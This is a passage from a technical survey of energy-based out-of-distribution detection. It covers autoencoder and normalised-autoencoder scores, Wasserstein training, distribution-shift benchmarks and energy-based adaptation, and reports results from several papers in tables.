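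Dividing the energy by ‖x − g‖² removes the factor a². But this ratio is undefined for the plain grey image g, and it magnifies small errors in nearly blank images. Adding a small constant to the denominator helps with both problems, though it also makes the score depend somewhat on contrast again.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Unfamiliar inputs can also have low energy because they share most of their features with the training data. Yoon and colleagues left out one MNIST digit at a time and trained on the other nine. The plain autoencoder's AUROC on the missing digit averaged 0.677, but it ranged from 0.902 for the 8 to 0.131 for the 1. A 1 is a single stroke, and other digits contain similar strokes. The AUROC for the 9 was 0.537, close to chance, and they point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9.

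Blacking out the top or bottom half of each digit gave an AUROC of 0.523, and joining halves of different digits gave 0.761. The autoencoder seems to rebuild each part of an image separately, without any check on whether the parts belong together.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry that gives some unfamiliar inputs low energy. As a small example, suppose every familiar input has the form (t, 0, 0) or (0, t, 0), so the data lie on two lines. A linear autoencoder needs a two-number code to reconstruct both lines, but with that code it also reconstructs every other point in the plane containing them. The point (3, 3, 0) therefore has energy 0, even though it is 3 away from the nearest line, while (0, 0, 3) has energy 9. With a one-number code, the autoencoder can't reconstruct both lines, so some familiar inputs get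 high energy.

A nonlinear autoencoder could reconstruct only the two lines, but its training loss would be no lower than that of a model that reconstructs the whole plane, so average-energy training doesn't favor the lines. Yamaç and colleagues apply this reasoning to the model trained on 4, 5 and 7. A 1 may lie among combinations of those digits, while an 8 lies outside them. To address the problem, they make perturbed copies of the training data and push reconstructions away from these copies, which makes the method contrastive.

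Detection depends heavily on the size of the code. With 9 as the missing digit, Yoon and colleagues' plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.626 with two code numbers, 0.825 with eight and 0.525 with 32. In practice, the missing class isn't available for tuning. For their main comparison, they picked the size that best detected plain grey images. This gave an AUROC of 0.537 on 9s, which suggests that grey images are a poor guide to this kind of failure.

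The score may have the same weakness on tabular data. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, compared an autoencoder with a deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of the Hopfield network with two layers of hidden units. Both learned only from normal rows, but the Boltzmann machine's contrastive training also raised the energy of its own samples. Its score is the energy with each hidden unit set to its estimated average. The anomalies were bank customers who accepted an offer in one dataset and network connections from denial-of-service attacks in the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 20 seeds.

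| Score | Bank customers | Network connections |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Boltzmann machine's energy | 0.713 | 0.995 |
| Average of the two rankings | 0.745 | 0.995 |

Combining the energy and autoencoder rankings worked significantly better than either score alone on both datasets. Seven other detectors, combined with the autoencoder in the same way, all made its results worse. Niimi's explanation is that reconstruction error adds up mistakes column by column, while the energy depends on how the columns fit together. So an autoencoder might miss a 20-year-old pensioner, because the age and the occupation are each common, and the energy might miss one odd value in an otherwise ordinary row.

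This explanation is untested because Niimi compares overall AUROCs and does not list the rows that each score missed. On the network data, the Boltzmann machine's reconstruction error helped the autoencoder as much as its energy did, so some of the gain may come from having a second, different model rather than from energy itself.

### Finding the spurious inputs and raising them

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, the normalised autoencoder, keeps the reconstruction error as its energy but adds the log Z term to the loss. Training then has to raise the energy of samples from the model, and the difficulty is finding them. An input with low error must lie close to its own reconstruction, which is an output of the decoder. The search can therefore begin among the decoder's outputs instead of among all possible images. For MNIST it works as follows:

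1. Train an ordinary autoencoder for 100 epochs.
2. Pick a starting code, usually from a store of codes where earlier searches ended and otherwise at random.
3. Take ten noisy downhill steps in code space on E(ψ(z)), the error in rebuilding the decoder's own output.
4. Decode the final code into an image.
5. Take 50 noisy downhill steps on the pixels of that image.
6. Change the weights to lower the error on training images and raise it on the images just found.

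Steps 2 to 6 repeat for every batch. If the autoencoder can rebuild blank images, the search tends to find them, and step 6 makes them harder to rebuild. A penalty on very high energies keeps step 6 from raising energies without limit.

The plane data from the PCA example show what normalisation changes. PCA with k = 1 returns the wide coordinate x₁ unchanged and has energy x₂². At a temperature of 0.5, the linear normalised autoencoder that fits these data returns only 75% of x₁, which gives

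E(x) = x₁²/16 + x₂².

The average training energy rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while the energy of (100, 0) rises from 0 to 625. The model is somewhat less accurate on familiar inputs, but its error now grows in every direction.

The next table gives AUROCs from Yoon and colleagues. ImageNet32 is a large, varied collection of small photographs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
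|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet32 | Plain grey | 0.005 | 0.966 |
| ImageNet32 | House numbers | 0.102 | 0.985 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA faces | 0.325 | 0.949 |
| MNIST | Half-blacked digits | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | Joined halves | 0.761 | 0.992 |
| MNIST, nine digits | Missing digit, average | 0.677 | 0.955 |

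The gain depends on where the search starts. The average on missing digits was 0.679 when Yoon and colleagues started the chains at training images and 0.682 when they continued them from earlier samples in pixel space. Neither was better than the plain autoencoder's average.

Normalisation also made small codes worse. With 9 as the missing digit, it lowered the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.723 for codes of eight numbers, but raised it from 0.525 to 0.926 for codes of 32. These were shortened runs, but they suggest that the method mainly helps autoencoders whose codes are too large. Comparisons between the table and other papers also need care, because Yoon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.371 on house numbers for Du and Mordatch's model, which was originally reported as 0.63.

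### Matching distributions instead of average energies

Particle physicists can use such a detector to look for unusual jets, which could be a sign of new physics. Jets are sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained autoencoders on simulated jets from events with top quarks, using eight measurements per jet. The unfamiliar inputs were simulated "semivisible" jets, a hypothetical kind in which some of the particles are invisible dark matter.

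The plain autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 while the reconstruction error kept falling. Shrinking the code from six numbers to as few as two did not help.

The normalised autoencoder failed in other ways. Its training minimises E₊ − E₋, where E₊ is the average energy of the training data and E₋ is that of the model's samples. Once E₊ was low, training kept reducing the loss by raising E₋ without limit. The steep energy surface then drove the samples to the edge of the allowed range, where they were no use as counterexamples.

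Replacing the loss with log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is smallest when the two average energies are equal, stopped the divergence. Detection improved for about 4,000 epochs and then got worse while the two averages stayed equal. The low-energy region had spread beyond the training data and included some semivisible jets. Samples from this larger region had the same average energy as the data, so the loss did not increase.

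The CMS Collaboration's solution compares the inputs themselves. It pairs each training input with a sample so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This smallest average is the Wasserstein distance. For example, suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the samples are 0, 1 and 5, and all of them have zero energy. The difference in average energy is zero, but the best pairing matches 2 with 5, so the Wasserstein distance is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.

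This distance rose when detection started to get worse, so the researchers could use it to decide when to stop training without any examples of semivisible jets. They then used it as the loss. Training became stable, detection was best when the distance was lowest, and the AUROCs were as good as or better than those of the normalised autoencoders. Retraining changed the AUROCs by less than 0.02. The method also worked when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the autoencoder no longer needed a bottleneck.

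The CMS Collaboration's method can make training take up to ten times as long. The distance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, because the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for n inputs with d measurements each. With eight measurements per input, halving the error takes 256 times as many inputs. For images, the method would need an approximation, such as averaging the distance over many one-dimensional projections.

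### A score with an uncertainty

Neither version shows how far to trust an energy where training data are sparse. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a Bayesian normalised autoencoder, which replaces each weight in the decoder's last layer with a normal distribution. Drawing many sets of weights gives many energies for the same input, and their spread is the uncertainty. Making more of the weights random destabilised training.

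The images show either jets from top quarks, which typically have three cores, or ordinary jets from lighter quarks and gluons, which have one. Each model trained on one kind, so the other was unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs, with uncertainties from 50 draws of the weights.

| Model | Top jets unfamiliar | Ordinary jets unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.391 |
| Normalised | 0.904 | 0.807 |
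| Bayesian, not normalised | 0.896 ± 0.001 | 0.432 ± 0.037 |
| Bayesian and normalised | 0.913 ± 0.002 | 0.729 ± 0.054 |

The plain autoencoder trained on top jets reconstructed the simpler ordinary jets too well, and normalisation largely fixed this. The Bayesian version did slightly better on top jets but apparently worse on ordinary ones, where its uncertainty was also much larger.

The normalised autoencoders have a drawback on top jets that AUROC doesn't show. At a threshold that catches 20% of these jets, the plain autoencoder wrongly flagged one ordinary jet in 107, the normalised one in 75 and the Bayesian normalised one in 69. A search for very rare events needs a strict threshold like this, so the plain autoencoder would be the better choice for it.

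Das and colleagues also tested whether the energies behave like negative log-likelihoods. They mostly did in a two-dimensional example with a known density, but the uncertainties were too small far from the data, where out-of-distribution detection depends on them most. For jets, the researchers trained one model on each of two kinds. The difference between the two models' energies had a correlation of 0.85 with a classifier's estimate of the log-likelihood ratio (0.88 for the Bayesian version). But training on jets was much less stable, and learning the temperature often gave energies on the wrong scale. The researchers instead set the temperature by hand using both kinds of jets, which is impossible when nobody has examples of the unfamiliar kind.

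### Searches that stop too early

As noted in the first section, an incomplete search over a hidden variable can only make the score too high. The excess can differ between inputs, which may change their ranking.

In the PCA example with k = 1, the energy is (x₁ − z)² + x₂². Suppose the search starts at z = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1, each of which removes a fifth of the distance between z and x₁. The familiar input (4, 0) has a minimum energy of 0, but its score after five steps is still 1.72. The point (0, 1.25), which is 2.5 standard deviations out in the narrow direction, has a score of 1.56, so the short search wrongly ranks the familiar input as more unusual. After 20 steps, the familiar input's score is 0.002 and the order is correct.

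Setting the threshold with the same short search replaces false alarms with misses, because the inflated scores of familiar inputs raise the threshold.

More steps do not help if the search is stuck in a local minimum. For example, the point (0, 1) lies on the ellipse from the first section, so its minimum energy is 0. But a search that starts near the bottom of the ellipse stops at (0, −1), where the energy is 4 and every small change of angle raises it. Starting from several values of z and keeping the lowest energy can only bring the score closer to M(x). If doubling the number of steps or starts changes the ranking of inputs, the original search was too short.

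An autoencoder's encoder estimates the lowest-energy code in one step instead of searching for it. Training makes that estimate accurate for familiar inputs but not necessarily for others. The estimated code's energy may therefore exceed the minimum by more for unfamiliar inputs, which helps detection. A thorough search over codes could remove this advantage.

### Checks before relying on the score

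The easiest check is to generate plain images in many colours and brightness levels and count how many have energy below the threshold, which requires no dataset of unfamiliar inputs. A model that passes can still fail on other inputs. The digit autoencoder did fairly well on plain grey images but was near chance on digits with half the image blacked out. Bouman and Heskes also recommend searching the code space for decoded images with suspiciously low error, using a grid if the code has two numbers.

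To test how much the score depends on contrast, one can reduce both familiar and unfamiliar images to a half and a quarter of their original contrast. If the energies fall to about a quarter and a sixteenth of their original values, the score depends heavily on contrast, and faded unfamiliar images may fall below the threshold. In that case, the error divided by the squared contrast is worth trying as a second score.

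Repeated training runs show how much a result varies by chance. Even the normalised autoencoder's AUROC of 0.975 on a missing 7 had a standard error of 0.024 over ten runs, so the standard deviation between runs was about 0.08. Comparing models saved at different epochs also helps, since the CMS Collaboration's plain autoencoder got worse at detection as its loss fell. If a plain image receives low energy in one run and high energy in the next, the score is unreliable for such images even when the average AUROC is high.

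The test data should include unfamiliar inputs both near to and far from the training data. Noise is of little use as a test, because every model in Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison detected it perfectly. A different dataset is a more useful far test, and leaving one class at a time out of training provides a near one. Each left-out class needs its own AUROC, since an average of 0.677 can include a class that scores only 0.131. Any unfamiliar data used to choose the code size or the stopping point should stay out of the final test.

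## Does a high energy predict that a model will fail under distribution shift?

A high energy sometimes predicts that a model will fail under distribution shift, but not reliably. Detecting a shift is different from being robust to it, which means still giving correct answers after the data have changed. An input can fit the training data badly in ways that don't matter for the task, and a model can be wrong about an input that seems to fit well.

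### Four combinations of energy and error

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A covariate shift, such as blur or new lighting, changes the inputs but not their correct labels. A semantic shift adds classes that the model wasn't trained on. If a classifier was trained only on cats and dogs, any label it gives an aeroplane is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may still be confident, because the aeroplane can have features that separate cats from dogs.

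Some covariate shifts are harmful too. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes shifts that keep the same possible labels but range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. A slight blur on a photograph of a mole is harmless, but a sticker over the mole makes it impossible to diagnose.

Energy and correctness can therefore combine in four ways:

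| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower energy | A photograph of an ostrich | Lung sounds from a different stethoscope |
| Higher energy | The same photograph, zoomed in | Healthy people imitating Parkinson's disease |

The ostrich example comes from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023). *ImageNet-OOD* scored images by the free energy of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original photograph had lower energy than 99% of images from unknown classes. Zooming raised its energy, and this share fell to 83.7%, although the classifier was still right and 98% confident. A typical threshold might still accept the zoomed photograph.

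Both wrong predictions come from *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021), which tested medical classifiers on data from new sources. It compared the free energy with the distance from an input's features to the nearest class, scaled by the features' covariance. This distance is a minimum energy over labels. Fitting it requires no counterexamples, though the features come from training with labels.

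| Task and new data | Accuracy, original source | Accuracy, new source | AUROC, free energy | AUROC, nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, earlier collection | 92.1% | 74.0% | 0.762 | 0.582 |
| Lung sounds, another stethoscope | 78.5% | 2.1% | 0.610 | 0.863 |
| Parkinson's disease, imitated symptoms | 82.0% | 26.7% | 0.959 | 0.999 |

Accuracy fell most on the lung sounds, where the free energy was the worst detector. At the 95% threshold, the free energy accepted 92.7% of the new recordings, while the nearest-class distance accepted 54.4%. The network's features therefore contained information about the shift that the free energy did not capture.

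The good result for Parkinson's disease needs some caution. That model has a single output, so its free energy is probably the negative of that output. The energy may therefore reflect the model's diagnosis more than how unfamiliar the recording is.

Park and colleagues also gave the skin classifier photographs of faces, and it labelled every one a vascular lesion. The free energy had an AUROC of 0.805 on the faces but flagged none of them at the 95% threshold.

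### Benchmarks that mix harmless and harmful shifts

Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's original 1,000. The images come from the same source as ImageNet, so they differ from it mainly in what they show. They then tested whether a score separates images of these new classes from altered images of known classes, and whether it separates wrong predictions from right ones. In the second test, every prediction on an image from a new class counts as wrong.

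The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks, all trained with labels. Each cell lists the AUROC for the free energy first and the softmax score second.

| Images of known classes | New classes against known ones | Wrong predictions against right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.799, 0.798 | 0.831, 0.869 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.515, 0.555 | 0.755, 0.808 |
| Images in other styles | 0.389, 0.480 | 0.664, 0.761 |
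| Sketches | 0.399, 0.464 | 0.709, 0.768 |

A sketch of a known object usually had higher energy than a photograph of an unknown one. If the aim is to find new classes, these sketches are false alarms. But the classifiers misclassified many of the sketches, which is why the free energy does better in the last column. It predicts errors to some extent, but less well than the softmax score in every row.

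*OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), runs a similar test on many more detection methods. It adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the familiar test set and leaves the unknown classes unchanged. For most methods, the AUROC on the harder unknown classes fell by more than 0.10, and for the softmax score it fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

The benchmark counts every flagged image of a known class as a mistake, because people would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But the classifier often misclassified such images, and its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixed set. Some of the false alarms were therefore useful warnings, which a single AUROC does not distinguish from the rest.

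A score can respond to a shift even when the network is untrained. When Yang and colleagues tested detectors on networks with random weights, the detectors tended to classify blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. A high energy on a blurred image may therefore partly reflect the network's architecture.

### Invariance and detection

The usual way to make a model robust to a harmless change is to train it on copies of the data with that change applied. A model trained with mirrored images learns to treat an image and its reflection alike. If it gives both the same energy, the AUROC on mirrored copies is 0.5, as explained earlier.

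Take the plane data from the PCA example, where mirroring swaps the two coordinates. PCA with k = 1 has energy x₂², so the point (2, 0) has energy 0 and its mirror image (0, 2) has energy 4. Now add mirrored copies to the training data and let a hidden variable choose between two lines. One line fits the data and the other fits the copies, which gives

M(x) = min(x₁², x₂²).

Both points now have energy 0. The model can still flag (3, 3), whose energy remains 9. But suppose a sensor fault adds 2 to the second coordinate, turning (0, 0) into (0, 2). The first model would flag (0, 2), but the second would accept it because it looks like a mirrored version of a familiar input.

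It is better for the detector to stop flagging mirrored inputs if mirroring keeps the label valid and the classifier can also handle them. A left-facing shoe is still a shoe when it faces right. But in a chest X-ray, a heart on the wrong side may mean a rare condition or a mislabelled image, so a warning is useful. A warning is also useful if only the detector was trained on mirrored copies, because the detector would then accept mirrored inputs on which the classifier might fail.

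*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that classifiers should ideally perform well under a covariate shift, but that people also need to detect the shift because performance often degrades. One way to do both is to train a classifier to ignore the shift and use a separate detector that isn't trained to ignore it. The detector's alarm then means that the data have changed, but only labelled examples can show whether the classifier still works.

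A model can learn to ignore harmless changes without getting worse at detecting new classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, training with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, raised accuracy on the mixed familiar set from 54.4% to 57.5%. On the harder unknown classes, it also raised AUROC from 0.608 to 0.631 for the softmax score and from 0.612 to 0.697 for SHE, a score based on stored feature patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on accidental features, which unfamiliar images may share.

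Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images is riskier. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary classifier with several trained to detect unknown classes, including one tuned on outliers with Liu and colleagues' energy loss. The classifiers trained for detection were better at it but less accurate on noisy images of known classes. For some methods, even slight noise reduced accuracy by about 15%.

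For detectors based on the softmax score, they prove a lower bound on the classifier's error on shifted images of known classes. The bound rises as the detection loss on unknown classes falls, but it matters only if the network treats the two kinds of images fairly similarly. They argue that gradient descent causes a similar problem for energy tuning. Their method trains separate measures of uncertainty for detection and classification, and they report that it matches the best detectors without losing accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. A separate detector trained only to lower average energy also avoids this loss of accuracy, because it doesn't change the classifier's weights.

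### Energy and prediction error in simulated rollouts

Errors are especially harmful when a model's predictions become its next inputs. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings. It can practise in simulation, using a transition model that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and action a. Once a simulation drifts from the recorded data, small errors can build up and make bad actions look rewarding.

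In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each transition an energy E(s, a, s′). They use contrastive training to lower the energy of the recorded next state relative to 20 false ones. They make each false state by perturbing the true state's code in an autoencoder and then moving it towards lower energy.

The score for a state and action is the lowest energy over possible next states, which the program estimates with a short search. If this energy is above a threshold δ, the program ends the simulation there and counts all later rewards as zero. An action that leads to unfamiliar states therefore can't gain value from simulated rewards beyond that point.

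On halfcheetah-medium, a set of recordings of a simulated running robot, the energy had a correlation of 0.79 with the squared prediction error. The test set combined ordinary samples with samples to which the researchers had added noise, and a difference between the two groups can produce a high correlation by itself. For example, if the groups are equally large and the noisy one averages four within-group standard deviations higher in both energy and error, the overall correlation is 0.8 even if energy does not predict error within either group. The result shows that energy can pick out noisy inputs with large errors, but not that it ranks the errors of ordinary inputs.

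The training loss doesn't guarantee such a correlation either. It is

−log [exp(−E(s, a, s′)) / Σ exp(−E(s, a, s′ᵢ))],

where the sum includes the true next state and the false ones. Adding any function of s and a to the energy changes every term by the same factor and cancels. The loss therefore never directly trains the overall energy level for a given state and action, just as a classifier's label loss never trains the level for a given image.

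The cut-off helped in practice. The table gives normalised returns for three simulated robots, where higher is better. The "penalty" lowers an action's estimated value when five transition models lead to different estimates.

| Version | Hopper | Walker | Halfcheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.0 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Without the energy cut-off | 93.5 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| Without the penalty | 69.3 | 66.0 | 54.9 |

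Removing the penalty hurt results far more than removing the cut-off, so disagreement between models seems to catch many errors that the energy threshold misses. Fang and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of training energies as a default for δ, but the values they tuned for the 12 tasks ranged from −10 to 5.

Another approach makes unfamiliar states costly instead of ending the simulation. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after a robot acts. They trained a variational autoencoder on image features from the same recordings, without labels. The planner then minimises

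distance to the goal + w × Σ reconstruction error of each predicted state,

where w sets the weight of the novelty cost. The next table gives the average distance between the final scene and the goal in three simulated tasks, so lower is better.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Pushing a rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
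| Moving a cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

A weight of 0.25 improved all three tasks, but each figure averages only five scenes, and the results for cloth vary erratically as the weight increases. Jing and Boularias suggest that too large a weight leaves the goal with too little influence. They also note that the method is biased against states the robot has never seen, even when those states would be useful.

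Their score depends only on how familiar the predicted state is. If the world model wrongly predicts that a push won't move the rope, the predicted state is familiar and has a low reconstruction error. The transition model's energy is more likely to detect this mistake because it also depends on the action.

### Test-time energy adaptation

If high energy often accompanies errors, lowering the energy of shifted inputs might reduce the errors. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TEA*, tested this idea on classifiers. They first found that the error rate rose with the free energy, and that datasets further from the training data had both higher energy and higher loss. Their method, test-time energy adaptation, then adjusts a trained classifier to unlabelled test images. It uses the same free energy as JEM and works as follows:

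1. Compute the free energy F(x) of each test image from the classifier's logits.
2. Start from random noise and take noisy downhill steps on F to generate images that the model currently gives low energy.
3. Change the weights to reduce the mean of F over the test images minus the mean of F over the generated images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then classify the test images.

Step 3 changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the network's features and contain about 1% of its weights. The method is contrastive because it raises the energy of the generated images.

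The table gives accuracy on images with corruptions such as noise and blur, at the most severe of five levels. "New feature averages" means only recomputing the means and variances in the normalisation layers from the test images. The entropy method, TENT, makes the classifier's predictions more confident.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 35.4% | 21.2% |
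| New feature averages | 79.6% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Entropy method | 81.4% | 63.1% | 26.3% |
| TEA | 83.3% | 65.1% | 31.7% |

The new averages alone can produce most of the gain on the two CIFAR datasets. A second network tests the energy step more cleanly because its normalisation doesn't depend on batch averages. On this network, TEA raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.7% to 83.1%, averaged over all levels of corruption.

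TEA can also make a classifier less accurate. On uncorrupted Tiny ImageNet photographs, it lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 51.7%, though recomputing only the averages lowered it more, to 45.0%. For a classifier trained on cartoons, TEA raised accuracy on paintings from 29.8% to 31.4% but lowered it on photographs from 42.7% to 36.1% and on sketches from 29.5% to 22.9%.

### What adaptation does to the detector

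Without the generated images, training could lower the energy of the test images without improving any prediction. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, lowers every free energy by 10. The CIFAR-10 photograph and house number from the previous comparison would move from −11.19 and −7.11 to −21.19 and −17.11. A detector with its threshold at −9 would then accept both images, although it flagged the house number before. Lowering the threshold by 10 would fix this, since the ranking is the same. TEA's loss would not change, because it is the difference between two terms that both fall by 10.

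A limit on the model can also prevent collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that shifted inputs will still tend to have higher energies than familiar ones. In the PCA example with k = 1, if half of the test inputs are familiar and half have shifted by 2 in the narrow direction, the original model separates them with an AUROC of 0.995. If the model then moves its centre to minimise the average energy of all the test inputs, the centre moves to 1 in the narrow direction, halfway between the two groups. For normally distributed data, both groups then have the same distribution of energies, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

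TEA has a similar weakness, despite its contrastive step. Its loss lowers the energy of every test image, whether it shows a blurred dog or an object from an unknown class. Yuan and colleagues' main tests measure accuracy on known classes and how well the classifier's confidence matches that accuracy, so they don't measure how much detection worsens. A year later, Zhang and colleagues warned that adapting a model to make more confident predictions also seems to conflict with detection, which needs uncertain predictions on unknown classes.

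Keeping a frozen copy of the original model avoids the problem. The frozen copy scores each input against the original training data, and the adapted copy makes the prediction. Adaptation can skip the inputs that the frozen copy flags, but this also excludes the most heavily corrupted images of known classes, which may need adaptation most.
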